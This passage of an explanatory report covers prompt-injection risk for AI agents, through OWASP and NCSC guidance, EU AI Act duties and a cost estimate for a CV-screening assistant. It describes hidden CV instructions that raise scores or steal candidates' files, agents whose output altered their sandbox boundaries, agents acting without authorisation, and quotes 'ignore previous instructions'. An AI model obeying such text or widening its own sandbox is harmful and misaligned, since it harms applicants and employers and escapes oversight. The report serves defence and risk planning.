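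The low count is therefore weak evidence that prompt injection is a minor risk. It is equally weak evidence that defences work, although Invicti, which sells security testing, takes it as a sign that they do.

Compulsory reporting could improve the record. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that a new reporting duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe security incidents, but an injection that misuses an agent's ordinary permissions may not qualify.

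### Accidental errors in the same data

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern to prompt injection, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. It rose from ninth to seventh in the final list. OWASP uses the term for any false, incomplete or unsupported output that is believable enough to influence a person or another system. The report quoted by Invicti warns that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when it drives a tool call.

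Most of these failures can happen without an attacker, and prompt engineering can make them rarer, for example by asking a model to support its claims with quotations. If the incident data are roughly right, a company may avoid more trouble by using prompts to reduce everyday errors than by using them to defend against injections.

### Designing for a model that will be deceived

OWASP's main advice to developers is to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when someone deceives the model, and to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". For excessive agency, its list recommends giving an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions.

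The entry on hidden context exposure, called "system prompt leakage" in the 2025 edition, now also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and internal policy text that the model receives but the user is not meant to see. According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of this text, keeping passwords and other secrets out of it, and never using it as the only control on who may do what. The recruiter's assistant can keep its rule against disclosing candidates' details, but the mail software should also check who is allowed to receive each file.

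Some specialists worry about how companies will apply this advice. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that security teams will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He said nobody can approve in advance what an agent will do, because it behaves slightly differently on every run. He would rather give agents more freedom to detect and repair their own failures. That could work for a bad shortlist, which the assistant can recalculate, but it would not help once a CV has reached a stranger's inbox.

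*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security. Fogel described attacks where lists of approved commands made the attacker's work easier, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Fogel considers Meta's Rule of Two useful for limiting damage but warns that attacks have worked with only two of the three risky properties present. He recommends credentials that expire quickly and monitoring that can stop an agent automatically, since an attack may be over before a person looks at the alert.

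Maccherone is right that feedback is necessary, and Fogel's examples show the danger of careless controls, but neither point is a reason to rely on the prompt instead.

### What the NCSC tells companies to do

Britain's NCSC treats prompt injection as a residual risk that someone in the organisation has to be responsible for. David C argues that no product can remove it, so companies have to limit its likelihood and harm through how they design, build and operate the system. He adds that they have to avoid language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

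David C recommends marking untrusted text, for example with XML tags, to make attacks harder, but he gives more weight to ordinary software that limits what the system can do. He is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. A buyer can apply this by asking what the attack success rate was, how many attempts the tester made, and whether the tester revised the attacks after seeing the product's responses.

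Monitoring is the other main recommendation. Companies should keep enough records to recognise unusual activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed tool calls could be an early sign of an attack, unless the attacker practised on a copy of the system.

David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection as they add language models to most kinds of software. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose developers had not protected them, and better defaults came after a decade of leaks. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers ignore prompt injection. The comparison is plausible as a warning about adoption, but developers in 2010 already had a reliable remedy and were not using it.

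In May 2026, the NCSC issued broader guidance on agents, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC asks organisations to settle who owns, approves and monitors an agent, and who can stop it. It sees the clearest benefits in repetitive, well-understood tasks where mistakes do little damage. Scoring CVs is repetitive, but a mistake can keep an applicant from getting a job.

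The NCSC issued interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, a company should first decide how much autonomy an agent will have and how much risk it will accept. It should then find out what safeguards the model already has, and add others wherever the consequences of failure would exceed the risk it has accepted. The NCSC also wants agents to run in a sandbox at all times, with a way to halt them immediately. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports the same emphasis on isolation, oversight and tight access controls.

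Other governments take a similar view. In May 2026 six national cyber agencies published joint guidance. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) presents it as practical help with assessing and reducing risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), explains that agents inherit the weaknesses of their language models and gives prompt injection as its example. The agencies' views are not fully independent, because much of this advice draws on the same few research papers and specialists.

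### Standards and law

The American, European and EU rules differ in legal force, but none of them sets a maximum attack success rate.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document the remaining risks to companies that buy an AI system and to the people who use it, but lets organisations decide how much risk is tolerable. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI describes direct and indirect prompt injection as threats to information security. An appendix to OWASP's new edition links the edition's ten risks to both documents, so a company that already uses the framework can find where prompt injection fits.

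The European standards body ETSI goes further in assigning responsibilities. Its baseline security standard for AI, TS 104 223, sets 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal, and gives separate duties to developers, system operators and those who look after the data. David C arranged the NCSC's advice on prompt injection to match it. ETSI has since issued a version as a formal European Standard, EN 304 223, which the NCSC's May guidance refers to. Companies can adopt it voluntarily or write it into supplier contracts.

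Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names several kinds of attack, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, but a CV that changes an assistant's output through prompt injection clearly fits the general description. The required measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act therefore allows for some residual risk, as the NCSC does.

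The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so Article 15 will generally cover the recruiter's assistant if it operates in the EU. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses that the Act lists individually. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

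The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (NCSC-IE, 2026), which Ireland's cyber agency wrote for public bodies, describes the regulatory position as clear and names the EU's AI Act, NIS2 cybersecurity directive and data protection law (GDPR) as sources of obligations. The obligations exist, but it is much less clear what attack success rate a regulator would consider appropriate for a system that reads strangers' CVs. A company will probably have to justify its own answer.

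Responsibility under the AI Act depends on who built the system. An employer that develops the recruiter's assistant and puts it into service under its own name is the provider and must meet Article 15 itself, even if it rents the language model from someone else. If the employer buys a finished product, the seller is normally the provider, but the employer must still follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. The GDPR also holds the employer responsible for candidates' data if it decides why and how to process the data. A contract may let the employer recover some losses from a supplier, but the employer still has to deal with the breach and the people it affects.

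### An estimate for one company

A company can use a simple estimate to decide which risk to reduce first. Suppose, using invented figures, that its assistant reads 200,000 documents a year and 20 of them contain a hostile instruction. The company can expect 10 successful attacks a year if half of them work, or 0.4 if 2% work.

An expected number below one can sound like safety. But if each of the 20 attacks has an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds in a year is

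1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

One persistent attacker can raise this considerably. Someone who sends 50 variants, each with an independent 2% chance, succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Real attempts are not independent, as the tests of frontier models showed, so the true chance could be lower or higher.

How much a successful attack costs depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose 19 of the 20 hostile documents come from applicants who want an interview, and each undeserved interview costs the company £300 in staff time. The last comes from a thief who wants the other candidates' files, and a leak would cost £200,000. If the assistant cannot send mail and the data have no other way out, the thief cannot get the files.

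| Expected loss in a year | Assistant can send mail | Assistant cannot send mail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hostile documents, 50% succeed | £102,850 | £2,850 |
| 20 hostile documents, 2% succeed | £4,114 | £114 |
| A thief sends 50 variants, 2% chance each | about £127,000 | £0 |

The last row is a separate case and counts a single leak, however many of the variants work.

Better instructions or a better model might move the company from the first row to the second, which reduces the loss by a factor of 25. Removing access to mail reduces it by a factor of 36 in either row. The two measures are about equally effective on these figures, but the 2% success rate depends on what attackers do. If the thief finds a text that works half the time, that document alone brings the expected loss back to £100,000 when the assistant can send mail, but gains the thief nothing when it can't.

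Removing the model's ability to send mail also costs money. If a recruiter spends a minute approving each of 4,000 invitations a year before ordinary software sends them, that takes about 67 hours, or £2,000 at £30 an hour. Against the 20 hostile documents at a 2% success rate, the change saves £4,000 in expected losses and is worth making. At 0.5% it would save only £1,000, but it would still be worth making if the company thought there was more than about a 0.8% chance each year of also facing a thief who sends 50 variants, each with a 2% chance of success.

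The number of hostile documents is probably the least reliable input. At the 1% rate in the CV study that Kingery reported, 2,000 of the 200,000 documents would contain hidden text, though in some it would be only keywords. If all 2,000 contained instructions to raise the score and 2% of them worked, the company would hold 40 undeserved interviews a year at a cost of £12,000. Removing access to mail would not prevent any of these interviews. The company would need someone to check high scorers' CVs before inviting them.

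An average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. With mail access and a 2% success rate, nearly all of the £4,114 average loss comes from a 2% chance of losing £200,000. A large employer could absorb that loss, but a small recruitment agency might have to close. Under the NCSC's advice, the agency should not give the assistant access to mail, even if the average loss looks affordable.
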